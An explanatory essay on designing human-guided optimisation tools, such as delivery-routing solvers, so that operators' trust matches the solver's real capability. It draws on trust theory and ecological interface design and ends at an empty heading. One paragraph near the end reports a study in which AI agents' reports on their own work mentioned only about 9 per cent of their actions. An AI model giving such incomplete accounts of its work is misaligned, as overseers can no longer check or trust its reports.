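# Designing human-guided optimisation tools for appropriate trust

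## What human-guided algorithms are and why trust matters

A human-guided algorithm is an optimisation algorithm whose goals, search or solutions a person can steer while it is in use. Researchers have built such tools for delivery routing, space-shuttle scheduling, the layout of diagrams and the planning of military flights. The operator who steers the algorithm also decides whether to use its solutions. Operators who trust the software too much will use bad plans, and those who trust it too little will reject good ones. *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms* (Thomer, 2007), an MIT master's thesis, sets out trust-based design, a method of building the tool so that operators can judge how far to trust it.

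### Optimisation and its limits

Optimisation starts with a mathematical description of a task. The description consists of constraints, which are conditions every valid solution must meet, and an objective function, a formula that gives each solution a score. Software called a solver then searches for a valid solution with a good score. If X is the set of valid solutions and f is the objective function, the solver looks for the x in X that minimises f(x), or maximises it if the score is something like profit.

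A delivery firm, for example, uses a solver every morning to plan its vans' rounds. The vans start and finish at the same depot. Each customer has a time window. A van that arrives before the window opens has to wait, and the delivery must begin before the window closes. The objective function is the total distance the vans drive. One morning the solver returns a 130 km plan that reaches every customer on time. The best possible plan is 100 km long, but nothing on the operator's screen shows this.

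A solver might stop at a 130 km plan because it cannot try every plan. One van can visit 15 customers in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and 20 customers in about 2.4 billion billion. Sharing the customers among several vans adds more possibilities. Exact methods such as branch-and-bound avoid checking most plans individually. Branch-and-bound splits the plans into groups and calculates for each group a distance that no plan in it can beat. If that distance is longer than the best plan found so far, the solver discards the whole group without examining its plans. When no group remains, the best plan found is proven optimal. A run that stops early can still provide a useful bound. The optimality gap is the difference between a solution's score and the proven bound, as a share of the solution's score. If the solver had proved that no plan is shorter than 95 km, the 130 km plan would have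 a gap of 35/130, or 27 per cent.

Proofs of this kind quickly become harder as the number of customers grows. *The Combined Van-and-Mopeds Routing Problem with Time Windows* (2026) notes in its review of the field that routing a fleet from a depot is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of customers. In *Learning to Search for Vehicle Routing with Multiple Time Windows* (2025), Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, found and proved the best plan for every problem with 10 customers within an hour, but found no valid plan for any problem with 20 customers in that time. The test was harsh because each customer had two or three alternative time windows and Gurobi used a general-purpose formulation. Exact methods designed for routing can solve much larger problems, but they also have limits. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026)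 report in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* that, after a decade of work on a standard set of 100 routing problems with 100 to 1,000 customers each and no time windows, 61 have proven optimal solutions. According to CVRPLib, the public library that hosts these test problems, current exact methods cannot solve problems with thousands of customers.

So most firms get their plans from a heuristic, a method that looks for good solutions without proving anything about them. The simplest is hill climbing, which starts with a valid plan, tries small changes such as moving one customer to another van, and keeps each change that shortens the total distance. The search ends in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though a better one may exist. Suppose two of the firm's vans each serve customers in both the east and the west of the town. Giving one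 van all the eastern customers and the other all the western ones would save 30 km. But moving any single customer makes the plan longer or breaks a time window, so the hill climber stays at 130 km.

Modern heuristics can escape such traps, and a good one leaves a gap far smaller than 30 per cent on standard problems. In November 2024, the *Benchmarks* page for PyVRP, an open-source routing solver, listed results averaging 0.62 per cent above the best known plans for problems with time windows. Queiroga and colleagues describe how research teams spent 30 days in early 2026 trying to beat the best plans that leading published methods had found for 100 problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. The teams submitted 1,932 improvements and bettered the starting plan on all but one problem, but the largest total gain on any problem was about 0.4 per cent. The firm's 130 km is therefore either an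 exaggeration for clarity or the result of an old solver, bad settings or a run stopped early. Such cases do occur, and Malasky (2005), in *Human machine collaborative decision making in a complex optimization system*, gave the risk of highly sub-optimal heuristic solutions as a reason for involving a person.

### Why keep a person in the loop

A solver works from a description of the job, and the description leaves things out. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003), a survey of a research project at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, presents this as one of the main arguments for interactive tools. According to the survey, solvers typically solve only an approximation of the user's problem, and people often know much more about the problem than they can specify in advance. The van operator may know that a street market blocks one road on Thursdays, or that a certain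 customer always keeps the driver waiting. A programmer could turn either fact into a constraint if somebody thought to mention it. It is harder to account for facts that nobody has thought of yet, and for events such as a breakdown at ten in the morning.

Klau and colleagues also noted that people at the time outperformed computers at visual perception, strategic thinking and learning. Someone looking at a map can notice at a glance that two vans cross the same district, which is the pattern that traps the hill climber. There is some evidence that this kind of judgement helps. In the Mitsubishi experiments, human guidance brought a plain exhaustive search for routing with time windows up to the level of the best algorithms then reported. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, studied planning on aircraft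 carrier decks and found that expert users' rules of thumb often beat an optimisation algorithm's plans, though they were often more conservative. Hardesty (2017), in *Researchers Add a Splash of Human Intuition to Planning Algorithms*, reported that MIT researchers improved competition-winning planning software by 10 to 15 per cent by encoding the strategies of strong human planners.

This argument from human skill is probably much weaker now for standard routing problems. When a free solver comes within one per cent of the best known plan, a person can save little more distance. The argument from missing knowledge holds up better, because it applies even when the solver is good. A solver can find the exact optimum of its formula and still send a van down the road where the market is held, if the formula leaves the market out.

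### From guided search to trust-based design

In *Human-Guided Simple Search*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2000) proposed splitting the work between a computer and a person. The computer did only the hill climbing, while the person watched the solution on a screen, picked promising regions for the computer to explore, and got the search out of poor local optima. They tested this on a routing problem much like the van firm's, with time windows and vehicles of limited capacity. Their simple prototype was competitive with most earlier systems on academic benchmarks.

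The later survey by Klau and colleagues extended the approach to seven applications, from job scheduling to protein folding, and introduced trust as a consideration. They argued that people often have to understand and trust a solution before they can put it into effect, for instance because they must justify it to others, and that people can better trust a solution they helped to construct. This argument treats trust as something to increase, but whether the solution deserves that trust is a separate question. A planner who has spent an hour helping to build a plan may well become attached to it even if it is poor.

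At MIT's Operations Research Center, Malasky treated the division of labour between people and computers as a design problem. His method, human-machine collaborative decision making, planned for collaboration from the outset, whereas designers usually added decision support to a human process or operator input to an automated one. He applied it to selecting, sequencing and scheduling teams of unmanned aircraft for reconnaissance and strike missions. His experiments showed potential for better and faster solutions than people or computers produced alone.

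Thomer wrote his thesis at the same centre two years later, with one of the same advisers, Cynthia Barnhart. He wanted human-guided algorithms to let people who know the work but not the mathematics use optimisation. These people cannot check the algorithm as its programmers could, so Thomer treated appropriate trust in both the algorithm and the final solution as necessary for using the tool well. He tested such a tool on the routing of military aircraft. The idea does not seem to have spread widely. In *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2022) knew of only one earlier experiment on trust in optimisation, their own study with eight cancer-treatment professionals.

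### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

The theory behind this work comes mainly from Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, which draws on research into trust between people, within organisations and in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a piece of automation, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The operator at the van firm is uncertain because they do not know how good the plan is, and vulnerable because they will have to answer for the fuel bill and late deliveries.

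Reliance is the behaviour of using the solver's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude shaped by beliefs about the automation. Trust shapes an intention, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator with vans due out in ten minutes may use a plan without trusting it. Another may trust the solver and still plan by hand on a quiet day, because typing in the changes takes longer than drawing three short routes. A record of accepted plans is therefore a poor measure of trust.

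Accurate trust does not guarantee good decisions. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, an experiment on dispatching delivery trucks, participants checked recommendations from simulated aids whose accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. They appropriately trusted the less accurate aids less, but they were significantly worse at checking recommendations whenever the aid was imperfect.

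Over-trust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. They connect these errors with misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, where people reject its capabilities. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of installing them.

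The errors are less dramatic at the van firm. An operator who over-trusts the solver assumes its 130 km plan is the best available and sends it out, which wastes 30 km. If this happened every working day, the firm would drive about 7,500 extra km in a 250-day year. The operator also has no reason to look for a better plan or complain to whoever maintains the solver. On another morning, the solver does find the 100 km plan, but an operator who under-trusts it spends an hour redrawing the routes by hand and ends up with 115 km. The firm then pays for the operator's hour and 15 km of extra driving, as well as for a solver whose plan it didn't use.

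The right level of reliance also depends on the alternative. If the operator's own best plan on the first morning would have been 150 km, using the 130 km plan was the right decision, even though believing it was the best possible plan was still over-trust. The operator needs a reasonably accurate idea of how good the solver's plans are and when searching for a better one is worth the time.

### Why optimisation is a hard case

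People usually judge a machine by learning how it works or by watching how well it performs, and both are hard with a solver. Liu and colleagues point out that modern optimisation software is complex, often non-deterministic, and works on an internal representation of the problem that even experts struggle to follow. Performance is hard to judge because a poor plan does not look like a failure. The *Royal Majesty* eventually ran aground, which made the error obvious, but the 130 km plan delivers every parcel on time every day, so the operator has no reason to reconsider it.

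Operators have an advantage over users of machine-learning systems, according to Liu and colleagues, because someone who knows the work can readily tell which of two plans is better, at least where the objective is clear. With vans, the operator checks the time windows and compares the total distances. But the operator can hardly tell whether an untried plan would beat both. Even many failed attempts to find a plan shorter than 130 km do not prove that none exists. And when the operator also cares about things outside the formula, such as the waiting customer or the Thursday market, comparing even two plans is no longer simple arithmetic.

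Liu and colleagues measured how much people can tell from a finished plan. Participants judged schedules for electricians visiting 9 or 15 customers within time windows. Three simulated solvers produced the schedules: a good one, one whose plans were 15 per cent worse, and one whose plans were 30 per cent worse. Ten of the participants could see the map, the timetable and the total distance but could not change anything. As a group, they rated the worst solver significantly below the good one. Their ratings of the good solver and the 15 per cent worse one did not differ significantly, and five of the ten trusted the 15 per cent worse one more.

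The study had only ten participants, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that nobody could see one. The result for the 30 per cent solver also suggests that people can notice a gap as wide as the van firm's. But these participants saw six plans from each of three solvers and could compare them. An operator at a firm normally has only one solver and no alternative plan for comparison.

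## Turning a theory of trust into design requirements

The van operator has to judge the solver from the screen, the manual and what colleagues say. Lee and See model how people turn such information into trust. A designer can use their model to decide what information a tool should supply and in what form, and then check whether operators judge the tool more accurately as a result.

### What trust rests on

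The model has three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance information covers what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. At the van firm, this could be a record of how much worse each of last month's plans was than the best plan a longer run later found. Process information covers how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. The van operator might learn that the solver moves one customer at a time and so can miss improvements that require swapping whole districts. Purpose information covers why the designers built the tool and whether the current use is one they intended. The firm's solver is meant to shorten total distance, and an operator who knows this will not expect it to keep drivers from waiting at a slow customer's door.

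Lee and See adapted these bases from research on trust between people, where the counterparts are ability, integrity and benevolence. Purpose is harder to apply to software, which has no intentions of its own, but they argue that software embodies the intentions of its designers. There is some evidence that people distinguish between the three bases. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, participants rated their trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant on three scales. Changes in the plant's performance most affected the performance ratings, while whether there was a fault most affected the process ratings.

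People can also trust a whole system or only one of its functions, sub-functions or modes. The van operator might trust the solver to put one van's stops in order but not to divide the customers between vans. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Other researchers argue that people see several components as one system, so trust in one affects trust in the rest. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes both views and notes that earlier studies largely overlooked differences between individuals. A routing tool probably encourages system-wide trust, because it presents one plan with one total, and the operator can't see which function wasted the 30 km.

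When people lack one kind of information about a tool, they infer it from another kind. An operator who has watched the solver produce good plans for a month may infer that its method is sound, and then infer from the method that its designers had delivery firms in mind. Conversely, an operator who reads that the makers designed the tool for delivery routing may assume that it uses a suitable method and will therefore do well today. Lee and See cite work by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with high trust of this kind. Trust suffers when such inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator sees, for instance when an operator has read in the manual that the tool finds the best route but then finds a shorter one by hand.

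Trust that rests on a single basis is fragile. An operator who trusts the solver only because of forty good mornings cannot tell whether a bad one is a fluke or a sign that something has broken. An operator who also knows that tight time windows can trap the search may attribute the bad plan to that morning's windows and keep trusting the solver on easier days. Lee and See take the general claim about fragility from studies of trust between people, but some results with automation fit it. People relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. *A-SAW* (2026), a study of a workflow in which AI agents draft software architecture, uses the three bases to explain why quality scores near the maximum did not produce high trust. Because this explanation came after the results, it illustrates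 the theory more than it tests it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability with three terms. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Suppose the firm reruns old rounds overnight and counts a morning as a success if the original plan was within 5 per cent of the best plan found. The solver succeeds on 60 mornings in 100. A well-calibrated operator would estimate about 60. An operator who estimates 90 over-trusts the solver by 30 points, and one who estimates 30 under-trusts it by the same amount. (Strictly, an estimate is a belief that feeds the attitude of trust, but it has the advantage that the firm can check it against a record.)

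Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Say the solver succeeds on 30 mornings in 100 if it runs for one minute, 60 if it runs for ten and 90 if it runs for an hour. An operator who estimates 55, 60 and 65 has the order right and is correct on average, but their trust varies by only 10 points while the solver's capability varies by 60. That operator will see little reason to start the solver an hour early.

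Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular time. Functional specificity concerns differences between parts. If the solver orders stops well on 98 mornings in 100 but divides customers well on only 62, an operator who trusts both functions at 80 in 100 will waste time rearranging stops and overlook the division between vans, where the savings are. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time and between situations. Suppose the plans need no repair on 90 mornings in 100 on every weekday except Thursday, when the figure falls to 20 because the street market blocks a road that the formula treats as open. An operator who assumes the average of 76 every day is 56 points too high on Thursdays and 14 points too low on the other four days.

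A single trust score would hide most of these errors. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises much research for still measuring trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and actual capability. A score of five out of seven could be over-trust in one solver and under-trust in another. The choice of questionnaire also matters. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared two trust scales and found that they measure different things.

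### How a display changes trust

According to Lee and See, people take in information by analytic, analogical and affective routes, so putting the right information on the screen does not ensure appropriate trust. The analytic route is reasoning from evidence. For example, an operator who sees a 130 km plan beside a proven lower bound of 95 km can work out that the plan might be shortened by as much as 35 km. This reasoning takes time and some knowledge, and even experts seldom make decisions by conscious calculation.

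The analogical route bases trust on categories, rules and reputation. For example, an operator may trust the solver because it comes from a respected company, or distrust it because a colleague calls it hopeless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

The affective route is feeling, which responds when the automation meets or violates expectations. Lee and See think that feeling shapes reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy players began to avoid risky choices before they consciously recognised the risk, while patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex played much worse. This is good evidence that emotion guides decisions under uncertainty, but only indirect evidence about trust in software. A boiler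 operator interviewed by Zuboff is a more relevant example. The operator had judged the boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy once a computer came between operator and boiler.

Because trust also forms through analogical and affective processes, a display can raise it without offering evidence of capability. In a survey of over 1,400 people that Lee and See describe, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Other studies found that cool colours and a balanced layout induced trust. More realistic images also made people rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A van firm that replaces its plain line map with satellite images should expect a similar effect, even though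 the 130 km route itself is unchanged. Designers can also use appearance to convey reliability accurately. In one detection experiment, the brightness of each source of information showed how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) revises the older theory at this point by separating a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. To judge it accurately, they need cues that are relevant and available, and they must notice those cues and weigh them properly. Satellite images aren't relevant, since a designer can add them to any solver. The optimality gap is relevant, but it's unavailable if the solver calculates no bound. Operators may not notice it behind a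 faint link, or may misread a 27 per cent gap as a 27 per cent chance of late parcels. Designers can work out what to fix by identifying which of these conditions failed.

### From advice to requirements

Lee and See end their review with a list of design advice, most of which tells the designer what to show, simplify or teach. Requirements worded this way would be easy to meet without helping anyone, because operators may never look at the past performance on their screen. *Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design* (Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser, 2025) aims to help users assess the system accurately. The table below applies that goal to Lee and See's advice, combining a few items that overlap. Its thresholds are only starting points, which the van firm would adjust. A "forecast" is an operator's estimate of how often the solver comes within 5 per cent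 of the best plan found by a longer run.

| Advice | Testable requirement for the van firm's tool |
|---|---|
| Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust | Operators' forecasts fall within 10 points of the true figure. A redesign that raises forecasts without making them more accurate fails. |
| Show past performance | Within 30 seconds, an operator can find out how far the last 20 plans fell short of the best plans found later. |
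| Reveal intermediate results in a form operators understand | After watching a run, an operator can say which districts the solver changed and whether it was still improving the plan when it stopped. |
| Simplify the algorithms and their operation | Operators correctly predict the solver's response to a change in 8 cases out of 10, and its plans are at most 2 per cent longer than those of the more complex alternative. |
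| Show the purpose, design basis and range of use in terms of the user's goals | Operators correctly sort ten jobs into those that suit the solver and those that depend on something outside its formula. |
| Train operators in expected reliability, mechanisms and intended use | After training, operators can state the success rate, explain why the search may stop too early and name two things the formula omits. |
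| Evaluate human-like features carefully | Operators who use a version with a voice or a persona make forecasts at least as accurate as those who use a plain version. |
| Reveal the context and help operators classify situations by the solver's capability | Before seeing the plan, operators correctly label 8 mornings out of 10 as easy or hard for the solver. |
| Show how past performance depends on the situation | Forecasts for easy and hard mornings differ by at least half the true difference. |
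| Consider giving the automation final authority in some time-critical decisions | The specification names who decides when time runs out, and a timed trial shows whether operators can check a plan before then. |
| Evaluate trust by calibration, resolution and specificity | The test measures each separately, including trust in individual functions and on individual days. |
| Train operators in how situations affect capability | Given unfamiliar rounds, operators can point to the feature that makes a plan doubtful. |
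| Consider the organisation, indirect exposure to the automation, and gossip | Trainers record what operators have heard about the solver, and a retest shows that false beliefs have gone. |
| Consider individual and cultural differences, and address differing expectations in training | The test covers every depot and reports results for each operator as well as the average. |

The first row takes priority over the others. If a new display makes operators happier with a solver that stops at 130 km, it makes the firm's problem worse. Designers apparently still need this reminder, since *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for calibrating trust and against efforts that only try to increase it.

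### Which kinds of trust an interface can change

A display that meets these requirements with one group of operators may fail with another, because people come to it with different attitudes. Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the sources of this variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes it as a stable trait that exists before someone uses a system and that varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Long experience can shift it, as *Remotely seeing is believing* notes, but a routing screen is unlikely to. The designer can measure it before a trial, to avoid crediting the display with trust that the operators already had. Hiring sceptics may not help. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation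 detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they leave this for further research.

Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state at the time, including self-confidence. An interface can reduce the operator's workload or warn that the morning's time windows are unusually tight, but it can't delay the vans' departure. Self-confidence matters because people tend to work by hand when they trust themselves more than the machine. In one experiment that Lee and See review, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. A tool could correct this by listing the distances of the operator's own plans beside those of the solver's plans.

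Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that it consists of initial learned trust, which people have before they interact with the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms as they use it. The interface has more influence over dynamic trust, which changes with each plan the operator sees. Initial trust depends more on the manual, the training and colleagues' stories, though a clear statement of purpose on the opening screen may still help.

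### Capable or understandable algorithms

Lee and See call their guidance tentative. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which helps people to trust it appropriately. Good performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. A simpler, less capable algorithm might then give better results overall, because operators would know when to step in. Lee and See do not say when this would happen and leave the trade-off to later research, so following their advice to simplify could do harm.

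Whether a simpler solver leads to shorter routes than a complex one depends on how often the complex solver fails and how well the operator can repair the simpler solver's bad plans. Suppose a complex solver finds a 100 km plan on four mornings out of five and a 130 km plan on the fifth. The operator cannot tell which morning is which and uses every plan, so the average is 106 km. A simpler solver produces a 104 km plan on four mornings and a 130 km plan on the fifth, but the operator understands it well enough to spot the bad plan and repair it to 108 km. The average is then 104.8 km, shorter than with the complex solver. If the complex solver fails on only one morning in ten, though, its average drops to 103 km, which is shorter than the simpler solver's even with the operator's repairs.

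This favours capable solvers on standard routing problems, where good software comes close to the best known plans. The case for simplicity is stronger where solvers often produce poor results that operators can recognise and fix.

Optimisation may also avoid part of the trade-off, because an algorithm can be hard to understand while its results are easy to judge. Hill climbing takes a minute to explain, but understanding it does not tell an operator whether today's plan is 2 km or 30 km too long. Branch-and-bound takes longer to explain, but it provides a proven limit on how much too long the plan could be, which an operator can use without knowing how it was calculated.

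Machine learning has a similar debate over the traditional view that opaque models predict better than transparent ones. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) report that the trade-off is less straightforward than researchers thought. They also cite findings that fewer than 1 per cent of studies of explainable AI, which tries to make opaque models understandable, involve users interacting with the models. Designers therefore have little evidence on how far an explanation can substitute for a simpler algorithm.

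### Criticism and revision since 2025

Lee and See's paper is a standard reference, but its popularity is weak evidence for the model as a whole. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, observes that researchers mostly cite the paper for calibration, resolution and specificity. They make less use of its fuller account of how context, the automation's characteristics and mental processes produce appropriate trust. Designers who rely on that account are using a plausible synthesis, much of it drawn from research on trust between people and on plant controllers.

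Another difficulty is that, for Schlicker and colleagues, actual trustworthiness depends on the person's standards as well as on the system. In their example, a novice might reasonably trust a medical system that is 85 per cent accurate, while an expert who is already more accurate than that might demand 95 per cent. The value of a 130 km plan likewise depends on what the operator could produce by hand, so requirements for the van firm's tool should state whose manual plan they use for comparison.

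The theory also assumes that operators can check what they see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) questions this for AI agents that report on their own work. The agents' reports mentioned only about 9 per cent of the actions they had carried out, and tended to describe outcomes instead. The same problem would arise if a language model summarised a solver's run. Designers can guard against it by linking each statement in the summary to the solver's log or to the plan.

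Benk and Sokol (2026) make the most far-reaching criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer, that the standard of judgement stays the same, and that the goals and options are settled in advance. These assumptions suit "small-world" problems, in which people can list the possible states and choices, but not "large-world" problems, in which people are still working out what matters. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who follows a tool's correct advice about the shortest path, finds no shelter there from a storm, and slips and injures their head. Although the advice deserved trust, path length was the wrong thing to ask about.

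They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and minimising total distance within fixed time windows is about as well defined as a practical problem gets. The van firm can rerun old rounds overnight and score its operators' forecasts. But a human-guided algorithm also lets the operator change the goals, which puts part of the work outside the small world. An operator who decides that a loyal customer should come first changes what counts as a good plan, so last month's success rate no longer applies directly. The firm can still require the tool to list the goals and constraints behind each plan, and test whether operators notice when one is missing.

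## Working out what the interface must show and let operators change

Once designers know what operators must be able to judge, they still have to decide which quantities to show and which of those operators may change. They could list the situations operators will meet and work out what each one requires. The van firm's list might include a breakdown, a closed road and a customer who cancels. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) argue in *Ecological Interface Design* that such a list cannot prepare operators for events that are not on it. Operators handle familiar events from experience, and they have procedures or aids for rare events that designers anticipated, but they have to improvise when something happens that nobody foresaw.

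Vicente and Rasmussen regard unforeseen events as the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, which traced the errors to unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. A van firm mostly risks late parcels, but the chance of unforeseen facts is also its best reason for keeping an operator.

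Their alternative is to describe the work itself. A properly functioning system satisfies constraints that come from its purposes, equipment, natural laws and company policy. A fault breaks at least one of them. Operators who can see the constraints can find the broken one even if nobody predicted the fault.

### A hierarchy for the van firm

The abstraction hierarchy organises these constraints by describing a work system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Each level covers the whole system in its own terms. Means-end links connect each item to the reasons it matters on the level above and to the means of achieving it on the level below. Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels for process plants such as power stations and expect other kinds of work to need more or fewer. Researchers have since applied the method to tasks closer to routing. Klomp's doctoral thesis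 on air traffic control, for instance, places safety and efficiency near the top and the shape of the airspace sector near the bottom.

The top level, functional purpose, describes why the van firm runs its vans. Parcels should arrive within their time windows, driving should cost little, and loyal customers should stay loyal. These purposes compete, since an extra van would reduce late deliveries but raise daily costs.

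The next level, abstract function, covers the quantities that any plan has to balance. In a power station these include mass and energy. For the vans they are time, load and money. A driver with a 480-minute shift who drives for 250 minutes, unloads for 150 and waits for 40 has 40 minutes left to absorb any delay.

Generalised function covers the activities of dividing customers among vans, ordering stops, driving, waiting and unloading. Physical function covers what the particular vans, drivers and roads can do, such as how much each van can carry and how fast traffic moves on each street. Physical form covers where everything is, including the depot, the customers' doors and, on Thursdays, the market stalls.

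The links between levels show how a small physical fact can stop the firm from achieving its purpose. On Thursday the stalls stand in a street (physical form), so vans cannot use it (physical function) and one of them has to drive round (generalised function). The detour takes 12 of the driver's 40 spare minutes (abstract function). The shift has room for the delay, but the van was due at a bakery at 10.52 and now arrives at 11.04, four minutes after the bakery's window closes, so the firm has broken a promise (functional purpose). An operator who starts from the late delivery can follow the same links down to the blocked street.

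Another designer might well put some items on different levels. The method also suits a power station better than a delivery round in one respect, because physical laws govern how a plant's variables relate, and there is no such law for whether a customer will answer the door.

### Choosing displays and controls

Ecological interface design makes the constraints of the work directly visible in the display. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that an interface should not make people think harder than the task requires. It should also support every way people control a system, whether by practised skill, by familiar rules or by reasoning about something new.

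A table with the entry "bakery, due 10.52, closes 11.00" makes the operator subtract to find the spare time. A time bar that draws the delivery window as a box and the arrival as a mark shows the eight minutes as a gap. The operator can see that a 12-minute detour will not fit, drag the bakery to an earlier place in the round and watch the other marks move. If no order of stops works, the operator also has to consider the spare minutes and space on the other vans.

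The hierarchy helps more with deciding what to show than with deciding what to let operators change. In *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016) distinguish observability, an operator's ability to gain insight into the work and the automation, from directability, the ability to use that insight to redirect resources, activities and priorities. They present both as requirements for teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft but report no test of either.

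A workable rule for the van firm is to show every quantity that limits or scores a plan. The operator should be able to change a quantity when they may have information about it that the solver lacks, or when the decision is theirs to make.

| Level | Show | Let the operator change |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Total distance, late deliveries, and every goal in the objective function | How much waiting matters compared with distance; which customers come first |
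| Abstract function | Each van's spare minutes and spare space | How many spare minutes a plan should keep in reserve |
| Generalised function | Which van serves whom, in what order, and where drivers wait | A customer's van; the order of stops |
| Physical function | Van capacities, drivers' hours, and the travel times the solver used | Whether a van is in service; the travel time on a road |
| Physical form | A map of the depot, customers and routes | A closed street; a wrong address |

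The rule also keeps some quantities fixed. The operator can take a broken van out of service but should not be able to raise a van's load limit to make a plan fit. Time windows fall somewhere in between, because the operator may know that the bakery would accept a delivery at 11.04, but only after telephoning to ask.

### What an ecological display leaves out

Suppose the firm builds all this and the solver returns its 130 km plan. The display is accurate, but nothing on it indicates that a 100 km plan exists, because the fault is in the solver's search and the longer plan breaks no constraint of the work. Lee and See identified this gap in 2004, when ecological displays showed the constraints of the work but nobody had linked them to information about the automation's own capability.

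Lee and several co-authors addressed part of the problem in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner et al., 2006). They worked on displays for a US Navy programme in which software produced plans for uncrewed vehicles. Experts sometimes questioned the plans and had trouble seeing how and why the planner arrived at them. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch of goals. An operator enters explicit goals, such as finding threats in a region, but also has implicit goals, such as not alerting the enemy. The planner pursues the explicit goals along with others that its designers programmed in, such as saving fuel. The operator and the planner therefore evaluate the same plan differently.

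On this account, asking experts what they want to see may make matters worse, because they are unlikely to ask about goals they do not know the software has. A programmer at the van firm might have added a penalty for using a fourth van. The operator would see three crowded rounds and an idle van and conclude the solver is poor. If the screen listed the penalty among the goals, the operator could remove it or at least understand the plan.

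For reconnaissance missions, Linegang and colleagues put three competing purposes at the top of their hierarchy: gathering intelligence, preserving the vehicles and staying secret. Their proposed map showed a red boundary around everything that endangered the vehicles and a blue one around everything that could detect them. Operators could split the red boundary into separate ones for enemy weapons, bad weather and the limits of the vehicles' range.

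The only evidence on this design is expert opinion. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive, but others objected to the basic idea of grouping information from traditionally separate categories. Linegang and colleagues argued that their theory predicted harsh reviews for features that exposed programmed goals, so they withheld judgement on those features. They may be right, but that interpretation makes it hard to use bad reviews as evidence against the theory. Testing whether the map helped operators predict the planner's behaviour would have been more informative. The approach also doesn't explain the 30 km, because an operator can know all of a solver's goals without knowing how well it achieves them.

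### Thomer's trust-based design

Thomer went further by including the algorithm in the design problem. In trust-based design, the designer considers the algorithm, the ways of steering it and the displays together, and checks that operators can judge every attribute of the tool that their trust should depend on. Thomer did this using the abstraction hierarchy, ecological interface design and several models of trust.

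The designer cannot leave the algorithm until last, because it limits what the interface can show. The van firm's hill climber produces neither a proven bound nor a comparison with better plans, and changing the layout or colour scheme cannot supply either. The firm has to add a method that calculates a bound, or build up a record of such comparisons from overnight reruns.

Steering also complicates the display, because a bound calculated before the operator's change can make a good plan look poor. Suppose the operator insists that a particular driver serve a loyal customer, and the solver finds the shortest plan that respects this, which is 112 km long. If the screen still uses the old bound of 95 km, the optimality gap is 17/112, or 15 per cent, and the operator may lose trust in the solver even though no shorter plan meets the requirement. If the software calculates a new bound with that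 assignment fixed and proves that no such plan is shorter than 110 km, the gap is 2/112, or just under 2 per cent.

A designer can check each attribute of the solver's performance, process or purpose against the same three requirements. The algorithm must produce the information, the display must present it, and the information must stay correct after the operator intervenes. For example, a list of goals meets the first two requirements but fails the third if it still puts distance first after the operator has prioritised waiting times.

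### What Thomer's experiment found

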